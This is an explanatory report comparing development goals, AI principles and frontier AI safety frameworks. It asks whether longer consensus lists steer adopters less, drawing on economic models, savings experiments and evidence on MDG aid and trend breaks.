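# Do Longer Lists of Agreed Priorities Steer Behavior Less? Development Goals, AI Principles and Safety Frameworks

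## What are these frameworks, and what would it mean for one to steer behavior?

A consensus list is a list of priorities, usually unranked, that many parties with different interests have agreed to. Governments have written such lists for poverty, health and the environment, and more recently governments and companies have written them for artificial intelligence. Most carry no penalty for ignoring them, but their drafters still hope they will change what the signatories do. A common complaint is that the lists have grown too long for that, because a government may pursue all of eight priorities but can pick the ones it likes from 169. Testing this complaint means comparing a handful of frameworks that differ in many ways besides length.

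### The frameworks

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) grew out of a declaration that 189 countries signed at the United Nations in September 2000, and they ran until 2015. They dealt with extreme poverty, primary schooling, child and maternal deaths and epidemics, among other things, mainly in poor countries. The UN Millennium Project's *Goals, targets and indicators* gives the original count as 8 goals, 18 targets and 48 indicators. World leaders committed to four more targets at a summit in 2005, and the United Nations' *Indicators for monitoring the Millennium Development Goals* (2007) describes how an expert group then chose indicators for them. The revised list, reprinted in the *Official list of MDGs* from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), has 8 goals, 21 targets and 60 indicators.

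The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) replaced the Millennium Development Goals in 2015 and run until 2030. They apply to rich countries as well as poor ones and add climate, cities, inequality and justice, among other subjects, for a total of 17 goals and 169 targets. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* lists 234 distinct indicators. The UN does not rank the goals or targets, and its Statistics Division writes in *Note to the reader* (2025) that "all goals and targets are equally important".

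AI ethics principles are short statements of values, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, for people who build or regulate AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted an influential set in 2019, with five principles for AI systems and five recommendations to governments. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted four values and ten principles in 2021.

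A voluntary commitment is more specific. A company or government publicly promises to do something, with no legal penalty for breaking its word. In 2023 the White House obtained eight such commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor these commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight more, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The main one was that each company would publish its own safety framework.

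These frontier safety frameworks set out how a company will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organization that evaluates AI models. This report compares the frameworks with consensus lists, even though each company writes its own, because the Seoul signatories agreed on what a framework should contain and because the frameworks are the nearest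 thing in AI to a short list with consequences.

| Framework | Who agreed to it | Items at each level | Ranked? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Development Goals, 2000–2015 | 189 governments | 8 goals, 21 targets, 60 indicators (at first 18 targets, 48 indicators) | No | UN agencies, largely from national statistics |
| Sustainable Development Goals, 2015–2030 | 193 governments | 17 goals, 169 targets, 234 indicators | No | UN agencies, largely from national statistics |
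| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | 42 governments at first | 5 principles, 5 recommendations, no official indicators | No | The OECD follows national policies but passes or fails nobody |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | 3 headings, 8 commitments, no official indicators | No | No official body; outside researchers |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 by December 2025 | 3 outcomes, 8 commitments, no official indicators | No | No common checker; companies report on themselves |
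| Frontier safety frameworks, 2023 onward | Each company for itself; 12 by December 2025 | 2 to 5 risk areas, most with capability thresholds | Not between risks; thresholds often rise in severity | Mainly the company, with some legal oversight |

Legal oversight of the frameworks is recent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two sources. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is unclear. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document matching its practices to both sets of rules. Some companies have also added their own checks. Since April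 2026, a trust that helps govern Anthropic has had the authority to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Even so, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, found that the reports rest largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

### One item, three levels

A goal is a broad aim, a target is a specific result under that aim, and an indicator is the statistic that measures it. For example, the fourth Millennium goal is to reduce child mortality. Nobody opposes that goal, and it is too broad for anyone to definitely fail. Its only target, 4.A, is to cut the death rate of children under five by two thirds between 1990 and 2015. A country where 90 of every 1,000 children died before their fifth birthday in 1990 had to reduce that number to 30. UN DESA lists three indicators for the target: the under-five death rate, the infant death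 rate, and the share of one-year-olds vaccinated against measles.

The first of these statistics restates the target. The third measures a means of reaching it, and a health ministry can raise vaccination in a year or two whether or not the death rate falls. So a government can do well on an indicator while missing the target, and "progress on the goals" in a study may refer to any of the three levels.

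### Steering and compliance

A framework steers behavior when it causes its adopters to act differently from how they would have acted without it. Compliance is the degree to which an adopter does what an item specifies, whatever the reason. An adopter can easily comply without being steered. For example, progress on the child mortality target was measured from 1990, ten years before the Millennium Declaration, so gains made in the first two fifths of the period counted toward the target before any government had a Millennium goal to respond to.

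Two hypothetical countries both have 90 child deaths per 1,000 in 1990. In the first, the rate falls by 4.5% a year both before and after the goals arrive, reaching about 28 in 2015. The country meets the target, but there is no sign that the goals steered it. In the second, the rate falls by 1% a year through the 1990s and by 4% a year after 2000, reaching about 44 in 2015. The country misses the target, but on its old trend the rate would have been 70, or about 26 more deaths per 1,000. If the goals caused the faster decline, they steered this country even though it missed the target.

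A trend that changes in the year a framework is adopted may have changed for another reason, such as a new vaccine, the end of a war or a run of good harvests. Steering is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the framework, and we can observe only what happened.

AI companies show the same difficulty more clearly. One White House commitment is to add watermarks or similar marks of origin to AI-generated audio and images. Several signatories make no models that produce either, and Wang and colleagues note that these companies satisfied the commitment "vacuously". Every signatory also reports what its models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know. They recommend that future commitments require companies to disclose what they did for each item, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing changed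 anything.

Selective adoption, or cherry-picking, is acting on some items of an agreed list and neglecting others. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, includes a mild example: IBM signed in Seoul and then summarized its existing AI governance practices, but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Selective adoption can occur whether or not the list steers behavior. A government that ignores the goals on forests might double its vaccination budget because of the list, or it might only relabel its existing vaccination program. It is equally selective in both cases, but the list has changed its behavior only in the first.

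### Attention, money and compliance as evidence

Researchers who look for steering mostly have three things to measure.

Attention is the easiest to measure, by counting how often speeches, national plans, newspapers or research articles mention the items on a list. It responds quickly, and the records often go back to before the list existed, which gives a baseline. These counts can show that a list changed what people talk about, but not that they did anything, and officials have an obvious reason to describe what they were already doing in the current vocabulary.

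Spending is harder to fake, because a dollar spent on schools can't be spent on roads. The Millennium list included a measure of it, the share of donors' aid going to basic services such as primary health care, basic education and safe water. But a donor can relabel an old project, and when aid pays for a clinic, the government that would have built it may spend its own money elsewhere. A rise in spending also doesn't show what caused it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was revising its framework after a model came close to the critical threshold for cyber capability, and that its new monitoring was adding roughly 20% in computing overhead. The framework's threshold might explain this serious expense, but so might the breach.

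Evidence on compliance comes closest to showing whether an adopter has carried out an item, but it depends on what the adopter lets others see. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies had published, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Companies have decent reasons not to disclose how they secure model weights. Stelling and colleagues graded the text of frameworks, and they acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice.

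Each of these measures needs a comparison to provide any evidence about steering: the same adopter before and after, adopters against non-adopters, or listed topics against unlisted ones. Comparing adopters with non-adopters is often impossible because too few non-adopters remain, as when 189 governments sign. Some companies sign and others don't, but they choose whether to, and the most eager may be those that need to change least. Wang and colleagues suspect something like this among the White House signatories, where the first companies to sign scored better than later ones.

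### Why counting items is hard

From the Millennium Development Goals to the Sustainable Development Goals, the number of goals roughly doubled (8 to 17), targets grew eightfold (21 to 169), and indicators roughly quadrupled (60 to 234). The usual comparison makes the list look 21 times longer because it sets the eight Millennium goals against the 169 sustainable development targets. Anyone who argues that length weakens a list has to specify which level matters. This is not obvious, since a minister may think in goals and a statistical office in indicators.

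One listed item can also bundle several policies. Millennium target 8.B, to address the special needs of the least developed countries, includes exports free of tariffs and quotas, more debt relief, the cancellation of official bilateral debt, and more generous aid. Those are at least four policies, and in many governments they would belong to different ministries. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before scoring anyone. The Seoul text has a list of eight items, but in an unnumbered paragraph above it the companies also affirm eight "current best practices", which are the White House commitments in the same order. Seoul is a list of eight or sixteen, depending on whether that paragraph counts.

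The number of indicators can also change when the things measured stay the same. In the MDG framework that the United Nations circulated in December 2007, carbon dioxide emissions and ozone-depleting substances shared one indicator, as did bed nets and malaria drugs for children. The official list of January 2008 numbered each separately, which added two indicators but no new measurements. The full list of sustainable development indicators instead counts some indicators more than once. It has 251 entries because thirteen indicators each appear under two or three targets.

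The priorities in company frameworks are even harder to count. In METR's table of the risks each framework covers, xAI has two, malicious use and loss of control, but the first includes both weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, which Amazon's framework lists separately. Google DeepMind had five risk areas until April 2026, when it merged misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) with the automation of AI research, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. This reduced the number of headings but not necessarily the range of risks covered. The frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

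Even with a perfect count, the effect of length would be hard to isolate, which is a bigger problem, because longer lists also tend to be vaguer, newer and less enforced. The sustainable development list is the newer one and still has years to run, and methods for measuring progress lagged behind its goals. A United Nations report on the indicators shows that in December 2019, four years in, 20 of the then 232 indicators still had no established method. Every current indicator now has one, yet the United Nations (2026) could give trends for only 139 of the 169 targets. If governments neglected the other 30, the cause might be the number of targets or the lack of data to detect the neglect. Koerber, in *Eyes on the data*, argues that one important reason for the slow progress is the way the UN built its goals around indicators, an explanation that could also apply to a much shorter list.

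The short lists help separate these causes because some of the lists are imprecise and some are not enforced. The White House list has only eight items, but one commits companies "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues doubted whether promises worded this loosely mean anything. The Millennium list mixed precise and vague targets. Target 4.A has a number and a deadline, while target 8.A, for governments to "develop further" an open trading system, has neither. Both targets faced the same competition from other items on the list, so if governments acted on only one, the list's length cannot be the reason.

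## Why might a longer list steer less, and when might it steer more?

A longer list can steer less only if people behave differently when they face more items. They might run out of attention, put their effort into whatever others measure, or pick the items that are easiest for them. Bargaining might also produce lists that are both long and weak. There are also good arguments that a longer list can steer more, since it can attract supporters and protect things that a short one leaves out. These mechanisms have different implications, so researchers can test them separately.

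### Limited attention

The simplest explanation is that people with many goals spend their time weighing them against each other and do less about any of them. Soman and Zhao (2011) tested this on savings in *The Fewer the Better*. Their main experiment involved 83 households in a small town in India, each earning roughly $30 to $45 in cash every two weeks. A financial planner and a social worker visited each family to help it manage money. They told some families to save for their children's education, and others to save for education, health care and retirement. They gave a control group no particular goal. Some of the families with goals also received envelopes for their savings, with a picture of each goal on the front.

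In *Choice Architecture in Consumer Financial Decisions*, Zhao (2018) reports that over six months, households with one goal saved 9.24% of their income and households with three saved 5.79%. At these households' incomes, the gap was $1 to $1.55 every two weeks. The envelopes also raised saving, but households with one goal saved more than those with three whether or not they had envelopes. The extra goals weakened the effect of the advice but did not eliminate it. Among households without envelopes, those with three goals saved 5.28%, while the control group, which had no goals, saved 3.54%.

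The researchers argue that people first deliberate about what they want and only then work out how to get it, and that goals competing for the same money keep them deliberating. They tested this in three laboratory experiments, with 194 people attending an executive course in Canada, 134 people from a consumer survey panel in Hong Kong and 149 from one in India. *Marketing saving*, by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, reports that the advantage of a single goal disappeared when the researchers prompted people to think about how they would save, such as what to invest in and how often. The advantage was smaller for people with more money left after basic expenses. Several goals worked as well as one when the researchers presented them all as serving the same larger goal. In *Wanna save?* (2011), Zhao therefore advises merging competing goals into one, such as financial independence.

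These studies are small. The field experiment had five groups, so about 17 households in each, and McKenzie is cautious about generalizing from what he calls "strange subject pools". *Building Consumer Savings with Fintech Innovations* (Financial Health Network, 2022) found the opposite pattern in data from Digit, a savings app. Users with several goals deposited an average of $114 more over five months than users with one. But Digit's users chose how many goals to set, and people with more money to save probably have more things to save for. *Goal Setting and Saving in the FinTech Era* (Gargano and Rossi, 2020) has a better design, in which chance determined which users of an app could set goals. It found that goals raise saving, which fits the Indian result that some goals work better than none, but it doesn't show whether one goal works better than three.

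Households are also a poor stand-in for governments. The experiment compared one goal with three, not eight with 169. In a household, the same one or two people weigh every goal, whereas a health minister rarely has to consider fisheries. Even a list of 169 targets might therefore give any one official only a few to consider. The comparison works better for a finance ministry or a head of government, who faces the whole list with too little money to fund it all, because extra goals hurt savers most when they were in that situation.

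Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simulated whole organizations instead. Their managers cannot trade a loss on one goal against a gain on another, so they look for changes that help every goal. When the goals are only weakly related, such changes are hard to find and the organization stops changing. By our own arithmetic, if any change is equally likely to help or hurt each goal, independently, then half of all changes help a single goal, one in eight helps all of three goals, and one in 256 helps all of eight. In the simulations, the problem got worse when employees' decisions depended on one another. Three remedies worked: giving everyone the same single goal, giving each department different goals, and changing the single goal over time.

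Governments already use the second remedy when they assign the health targets to the health ministry. They also weigh goals against each other every year when they write a budget, which the simulated managers could not do. So a long list would probably paralyze a government less than the simulation suggests, though the simulation may be fairly accurate for a small regulator or a company's safety team.

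The most relevant data on real institutions come from French manufacturers. In *What Do Multiple Objectives Really Mean for Performance?*, Obloj and Sengul (2019) compared the objectives that firms pursued with how the firms performed. For most objectives, firms did better on a metric when they made it an objective, and worse on it as they added others. Sengul adds, in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, that this decline was smaller in firms with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay, and larger in those that relied on information technology to coordinate. Firms choose their own objectives, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between firms that choose many and firms that choose few. Still, the data show the same dilution as the savings experiment.

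### Effort follows measurement

Limited attention would weaken a list even if every item were equally easy to check. But some items are much easier to check than others, and this can distort effort even on a list of only two items.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a model to show the conditions under which the critics are right.

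In the model, a worker divides time between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. An extra hour is equally burdensome on either task, but only an hour on the first earns a bonus, so any bonus leads the worker to drop the second task. The model assumes that people willingly do some work for a fixed wage, so without a bonus the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. If the second task is essential, the employer should therefore pay a flat wage, even if it can measure the first task perfectly. The central result is that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it get harder to measure.

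Most tasks compete less completely than this. The best bonus rate on the measured task is then

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much more burdensome one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. The denominator accounts for the worker's dislike of risk (r) and measurement error (σ²). Suppose there is no measurement error, so the denominator is 1, and B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1. The best bonus falls to 0.5 if C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and to zero if C₁₂ equals C₂₂. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is above 1.

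Nobody pays governments a bonus for each development goal, but rankings, press coverage and aid can play a similar role. The model then implies that a new item will attract effort if outsiders measure it, partly at the expense of the items it competes with. An unmeasured item will attract little effort and leave the rest of the list much as it was. In this model, length does no harm by itself, and a short list with one measurable item could distort behavior more than a long list with none.

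Reputation works somewhat differently from pay. In *The economics of career concerns, part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) model government officials who work hard because they want others to think well of them. Officials have weaker incentives when their agency has several missions, so length has an effect of its own in this model. The problem is worse when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is really pursuing. The model seems to fit a government that has signed an optional list, because outsiders often can't tell which of the 169 targets it is trying to meet. In *Socially Responsible Agencies*, Tirole (2023) applies similar reasoning to central banks that take on climate goals, and warns that they may become less accountable.

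### Choosing the cheap items

Adopters of an optional list get credit for whichever items they act on, so it is natural to start with the convenient ones. A longer list has more of these. A toy example shows how strong the effect could be.

Suppose each item takes an amount of effort that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other items. The adopter knows these amounts and gets full credit for completing any three items, however long the list is. On a list of n items, the easiest takes 1/(n+1) on average, the second easiest 2/(n+1) and the third 3/(n+1), for a total of 6/(n+1). That is 0.67 for eight items, 0.33 for 17 and 0.035 for 169. If effort is a rough guide to how much the adopter has to change, an adopter who picks the three easiest items has to change about a twentieth as much under the longest list as under the shortest.

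A list whose items are all required has the opposite problem. If an adopter has an independent 0.95 probability of succeeding at each item, it succeeds at all n items with probability 0.95ⁿ.

| Toy example | 8 items | 17 items | 169 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional list: average cost of the three cheapest items | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.035 |
| Ranked list: average cost of the top three items | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
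| List scored by share completed: average cost of the cheapest three eighths | 0.67 | 1.17 | 11.9 |
| All-required list: chance of completing everything | 66% | 42% | 0.02% |

The result for the optional list depends heavily on how credit is given. If the items are ranked and only the top three earn credit, completing those three costs 1.5 in total on average, however long the list is, provided that the ranking is unrelated to cost. (If the adopters negotiate the ranking, they may put low-cost items at the top.) If outsiders instead score the share of items completed, the adopter must complete about 63 of 169 items to match a score of three out of eight, and its total cost rises from 0.67 to 11.9. If it kept its total cost at 0.67, it could complete about 14 of the 169 items, for a score of 8%. It might work harder to avoid such a low score, or it might stop caring about the score.

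A list that requires success on every item can also steer behavior less as it grows. An adopter who makes one uncertain item certain raises the chance of full success by 3.5 percentage points on the list of eight, but by less than 0.001 points on the list of 169. Once an adopter is almost certain to miss at least one item, it has little reason to work on any particular item unless each miss brings its own penalty. These figures assume that items succeed or fail independently. If they tend to succeed or fail together, as they might in a country with a capable civil service, the chance of completing everything falls much more slowly as the list grows.

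Unlike the adopter in the toy example, some real adopters also take on expensive items for domestic reasons, and most get somewhat more credit for doing more. The example shows how cherry-picking could make a longer list weaker, but its numbers don't predict how any government will behave.

### Why agreed lists grow

Parties that negotiate a list have good reasons to add items and few to remove them. A delegation that gets its own subject onto the list can show the result at home, while all the parties share the burden of the extra item. A delegation that objects to another's item loses goodwill and invites an objection in return. When a text needs everyone's consent, any party that likes an item can block its removal, so those who dislike it may settle for weaker wording. Many governments bargained over the 169 sustainable development targets, whereas International Monetary Fund staff negotiate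 loan conditions with the borrowing government.

The UN's mandates, the instructions that member states give to UN bodies, are a well-documented case of a growing list. In the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025), the secretariat counted more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946. The average resolution of the three main bodies in 2024 was more than 3,000 words long, nearly three times the average thirty years earlier. States add mandates much more often than they remove them. Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) reports that more than 85% of mandates have no provision for review or termination, and The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025) adds that states never revisit most of them. Attempts to trim the mandates go back to 1954. The last big attempt, in 2006, considered them one at a time and became unmanageable.

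Peacekeeping has the same problem. Diplomats speak of "Christmas-tree" mandates, to which every Security Council member adds an item. Security Council Report's *Is Christmas Really Over?* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres complained in 2018 that the mission in South Sudan could not possibly carry out its 209 tasks. Côte d'Ivoire and the Netherlands then drafted a resolution on how the Council should write mandates, but it stalled because some permanent members were reluctant.

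But lists can shrink. In 2026 the United States led negotiations on a narrower mandate for South Sudan. Its representative told the Council that the new text cut capacity-building and development work to focus on core security tasks, according to a United Nations transcript. Some other members welcomed what they called a "rationalized" mandate, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Hossain (2026), in *UN80*, reports that in March 2026 the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 for a resolution calling for review clauses in new mandates. The human rights group ISHR notes that the resolution also calls for expiry dates where appropriate. It is too early to know whether states will use either.

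This kind of growth makes it harder to blame a list's failures on its length, because the bargaining that lengthens a list also tends to leave it underfunded. In more than 15% of its 2024 resolutions, the General Assembly asked for new work "within existing resources", a phrase over four times as common as in 2000, according to the United Nations. If the UN does some of this work badly, the reason may be a lack of funding, and the work might have failed on a short list too. The secretariat also has an interest in this argument, since it has to carry out the mandates. And mandates are instructions to an organization, whereas the development goals and AI principles are meant to change their adopters' own behavior, so the UN's experience is better evidence about how lists grow than about how growth affects governments.

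### The case for breadth

Governments and companies lengthen lists partly because they can't say no to one another, but a broad list can also bring in supporters who would have stayed away from a narrow one. If a longer list changes each adopter's behavior half as much, it still has more effect in total once it attracts more than twice as many adopters. The UN's development goals can't have gained many governments this way, because 189 had signed the first declaration and only 193 could sign the second. Any other new support had to come from ministries, cities and charities within countries, which could now cite the list when they asked for money. A longer list of AI principles could gain more adopters, because many AI companies have not signed anything.

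Extra items can also drive supporters away. Pakistan, China and Russia abstained when the Security Council renewed the South Sudan mission's mandate in 2025, and UN Geneva (2025) quotes Pakistan's representative complaining about issues with "no direct link" to the mission. A longer list probably helps a coalition when members are indifferent to one another's items, and hurts it when members object to those items.

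A longer list can also protect goals that a short list would harm. In the Holmstrom and Milgrom model, rewarding basic skills causes teachers to neglect writing. A school system could respond by testing writing as well. Similarly, if a development list covers vaccination but not clean water, and both depend on the same health workers, clean water may get less effort than it would with no list. Adding it could restore some of that effort, but only if outsiders can measure the new goal, because a vague line about water would leave the health workers' incentives unchanged.

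Several measures are also harder to game than one. A health ministry that has to answer for child deaths as well as measles vaccination can't stop once the vaccination rate is up. Korn Ferry's *Goals Gone Wild*, which summarizes an academic critique of goal setting, repeats its advice to make goals as comprehensive as possible for similar reasons. The measures were only weakly related in the simulations where adding more froze the organization, so those results may not conflict with this advice. Vaccination and child deaths are closely related, so one policy can improve both. It may therefore be useful to add indicators under an existing target and harmful to add unrelated targets, and a count that combines indicators and targets could miss both effects.

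Even separate goals may compete less than they appear to. Obloj and Sengul found that pursuing several objectives had a drawback but also eased the trade-offs between them. When firms pursued two goals at once, such as efficiency and quality, performance on the two moved together more closely. Sengul suggests that these firms discover changes that help with both, such as a process that improves quality without reducing efficiency. A ministry that works on school meals might likewise find changes that help with both nutrition and attendance.

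Finally, freedom to choose is valuable if adopters choose well. A landlocked country can do little for the oceans, but it may have an unusually bad problem with malaria or air pollution. Suppose each item in the toy example has a benefit between 0 and 1 instead of a cost, and the adopter picks the three most beneficial. Their total benefit averages 3 − 6/(n+1), which is 2.33 for eight items, 2.67 for 17 and 2.96 for 169. A longer list therefore lets a conscientious adopter do more good, even though it also lets a cynical one do almost nothing. But the gains shrink as the list grows, and going from eight items to 17 adds slightly more than going from 17 to 169. The United Nations makes a related point when it asks member states to let the Secretary-General assign tasks to the bodies best able to do them, instead of naming a body in each resolution.

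### What each mechanism predicts

All of these mechanisms could operate at once, but they leave different traces.

| Mechanism | What should happen if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | As a list grows, older items lose attention and money, even if they are cheap and easy to measure. The loss is greatest among people responsible for the whole list. | Older items hold steady after new ones arrive. |
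| Effort follows measurement | Measured items gain and competing unmeasured ones lose, on short lists and long ones. | Measured and unmeasured items do equally well. |
| Choosing cheap items | Adopters of longer optional lists act on cheaper items, or ones they had nearly completed. Ranking the items reduces this. | Adopters take on costly items as often as cheap ones. |
| All-required lists | Full compliance falls steeply with length, while the share of items completed falls much less. | Full compliance is as common on long lists as on short ones. |
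| Bargaining | Later additions are vaguer and have less money behind them. Length matters little among items that are equally clear and well funded. | Clear, well-funded items still do worse on longer lists. |
| Breadth | Newly listed topics gain on similar unlisted ones without equal losses elsewhere, or the list attracts new adopters. | New items gain nothing, or gain only at the expense of older ones. |

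Cherry-picking is the hardest pattern to interpret. Adopters ignore most of the list whether they choose easy items or useful ones, so we have to look at which items they chose. If a government picks a target it was already on course to meet, and progress continues at the old rate, it has probably chosen a convenient one. If it picks a problem that is unusually severe in that country, and progress then speeds up by more than in similar countries that chose other targets, the longer list may have helped.

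## Did the eight Millennium Development Goals change attention, aid and outcomes?

The evidence that the Millennium Development Goals worked is mixed, although critics of the 169 Sustainable Development targets often assume that the shorter list did. After 2000, donors spent far more on HIV, and child deaths in poor countries fell much faster than before. But progress on drinking water and hunger, which were also on the list, fell behind earlier trends. Several of the improvements also began before the goals existed.

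### Who talked about the goals

The goals got little attention at first. McArthur and Zhang (2015), in *Who talked (and thought) about the Millennium Development Goals?*, searched twelve large English-language newspapers for mentions of the goals from September 2000 to the end of 2014. Of these, only the *New York Times* covered the summit that launched the goals. Coverage peaked at nearly 400 articles in 2005, followed by 225 in 2008 and 214 in 2010. In all three years, September had at least twice as many articles as any other month because the UN held its summits then. Coverage varied widely by country. *USA Today* mentioned the goals in only five articles in fourteen years, while major papers in India and Nigeria, whose records cover a shorter period, mentioned them at the highest rates in the study.

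Researchers' attention to the goals was just as uneven. The medical journal *The Lancet* published 1,223 pieces that mentioned them between 2002 and 2014, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published 32. Three leading general economics journals published ten in total. At the World Bank, which helps finance many of the governments that were supposed to pursue the goals, about 6.5% of research papers mentioned them. At the Asian and Inter-American development banks, the share was around 2%.

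These counts have no baseline, because the researchers searched for a name that did not exist before 2000. A count of articles about child deaths or sanitation before and after 2000 would be more informative. McArthur and Zhang think it is probably no coincidence that health had both the liveliest academic debate and the largest gains. They may be right, but journals could also have published more about health because it received more funding.

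There is less evidence about the goals' effect on national policy. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General called on countries with poverty reduction strategies to revise them to fit the goals, so mentions of the goals in later plans are hard to interpret. Kenny and Sumner (2011), in *More Money or More Development*, found limited improvement in rich countries' development policies other than the amount of aid, and weaker evidence of policy change in poor countries.

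### Where the money went

Aid rose, and Kenny and Sumner think the goals may have helped. Lockwood's *What have the MDGs achieved?* summarizes their findings that aid grew after 2000, though not as a share of rich countries' GDP, and that more of it went to the poorest countries. But Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, dates the upturn in total aid to 1999, before the goals were adopted and after several years of decline.

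The division of aid between sectors is more revealing. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) tabulates the main donor countries' annual aid commitments in 2011 dollars. The percentages are shares of the aid that donors assigned to a sector, and we calculated the last column.

| Sector | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 | Growth in dollars, first period to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
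| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 1% ($0.4 billion) | 4% ($2.1 billion) | 7% ($5.7 billion) | 14-fold |
| Education | 10% ($3.6 billion) | 14% ($7.4 billion) | 12% ($9.6 billion) | 2.6-fold |
| Other health | 6% ($2.3 billion) | 8% ($4.1 billion) | 6% ($5.3 billion) | 2.3-fold |
| Water and sanitation | 10% ($3.6 billion) | 7% ($3.8 billion) | 7% ($5.9 billion) | 1.7-fold |
| Agriculture | 7% ($2.8 billion) | 5% ($2.8 billion) | 5% ($4.6 billion) | 1.7-fold |
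| Economic infrastructure | 32% ($11.8 billion) | 21% ($11.5 billion) | 22% ($18.2 billion) | 1.5-fold |

Social services rose from 43% of this aid to 55%, a shift consistent with the goals, though HIV alone accounts for nearly half of the increase. Other health spending grew about as fast as total sector aid, which rose 2.2-fold. Water and sanitation received a smaller share than before despite having a target of their own. Agriculture's share also fell, even though the Millennium list had a numerical target for hunger.

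A donor could also spend more on education without helping the countries where the fewest children finish primary school. Thiele, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2007) looked for this in *Do Donors Target Aid in Line with the Millennium Development Goals?* They compared aid by sector with each recipient's standing on the corresponding goal, using Tobit models, which are regressions suited to data with many zeros, such as sectors where a donor gives a country nothing. They found that the fight against HIV had shaped how donors allocated aid, but that for primary education there was a considerable gap between what donors said and where the money went. Their study covers only the early years of the goals. In a later study, *The Global Partnership for Development*, Kenny and Dykstra (2013) found only a weak link between the additional aid and progress in the areas that the goals covered.

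Even the shift toward HIV may not have been caused by the list. Nicoli Nattrass, who wrote the HIV case study for the *Power of Numbers* project, argues that the activists came first, since their movement was already raising money before 2000 and Peter Piot, then head of the UN's AIDS program, made sure the disease got onto the list. Activists then used the goals in their lobbying and later won an additional target on access to treatment. The list may therefore have helped a campaign that would have been powerful anyway.

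### Two ways to look for faster progress

Friedman tested whether progress accelerated after the Millennium Declaration, using 19 of the goals' indicators in developing countries from 1990 to 2010. He allowed each indicator to have one break in its trend. In simplified form, the model is

ln(y) = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Here y is the indicator, t is the year, T is a possible break year, and D is 0 before the break and 1 from then on. The indicator grows at rate b before the break and b + d after it, and c allows for a sudden jump. Friedman fitted the model with every break year from 1992 to 2008, kept the year that fitted best, and then tested whether the change was statistically significant. Trying 17 years makes a false positive more likely, so he required a p-value below 0.05/17, or about 0.003. A break in 2000 or earlier came too soon to be an effect of the declaration.

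Across all the developing countries in Friedman's data, ten of the 19 indicators had no significant break in trend, six began improving faster in 2000 or earlier, only one did so later, and two slowed down. He repeated the analysis for the poorest countries alone, and for both groups without the countries that influenced the results most. Debt payments were the only indicator that improved faster after 2000 in all four versions. Infant and under-five mortality, HIV prevalence and output per worker had all started improving faster by 2000.

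Friedman also ran the test on nine indicators that were not on the list, such as food production, military spending and lung cancer. None of these sped up before 2001. So the topics on the list already had momentum the others lacked, probably because the drafters took many of their targets from UN conferences and campaigns of the 1990s. The comparison is rough, and the lung cancer data cover only 23 countries. Friedman notes that topics the drafters considered and rejected would be better controls.

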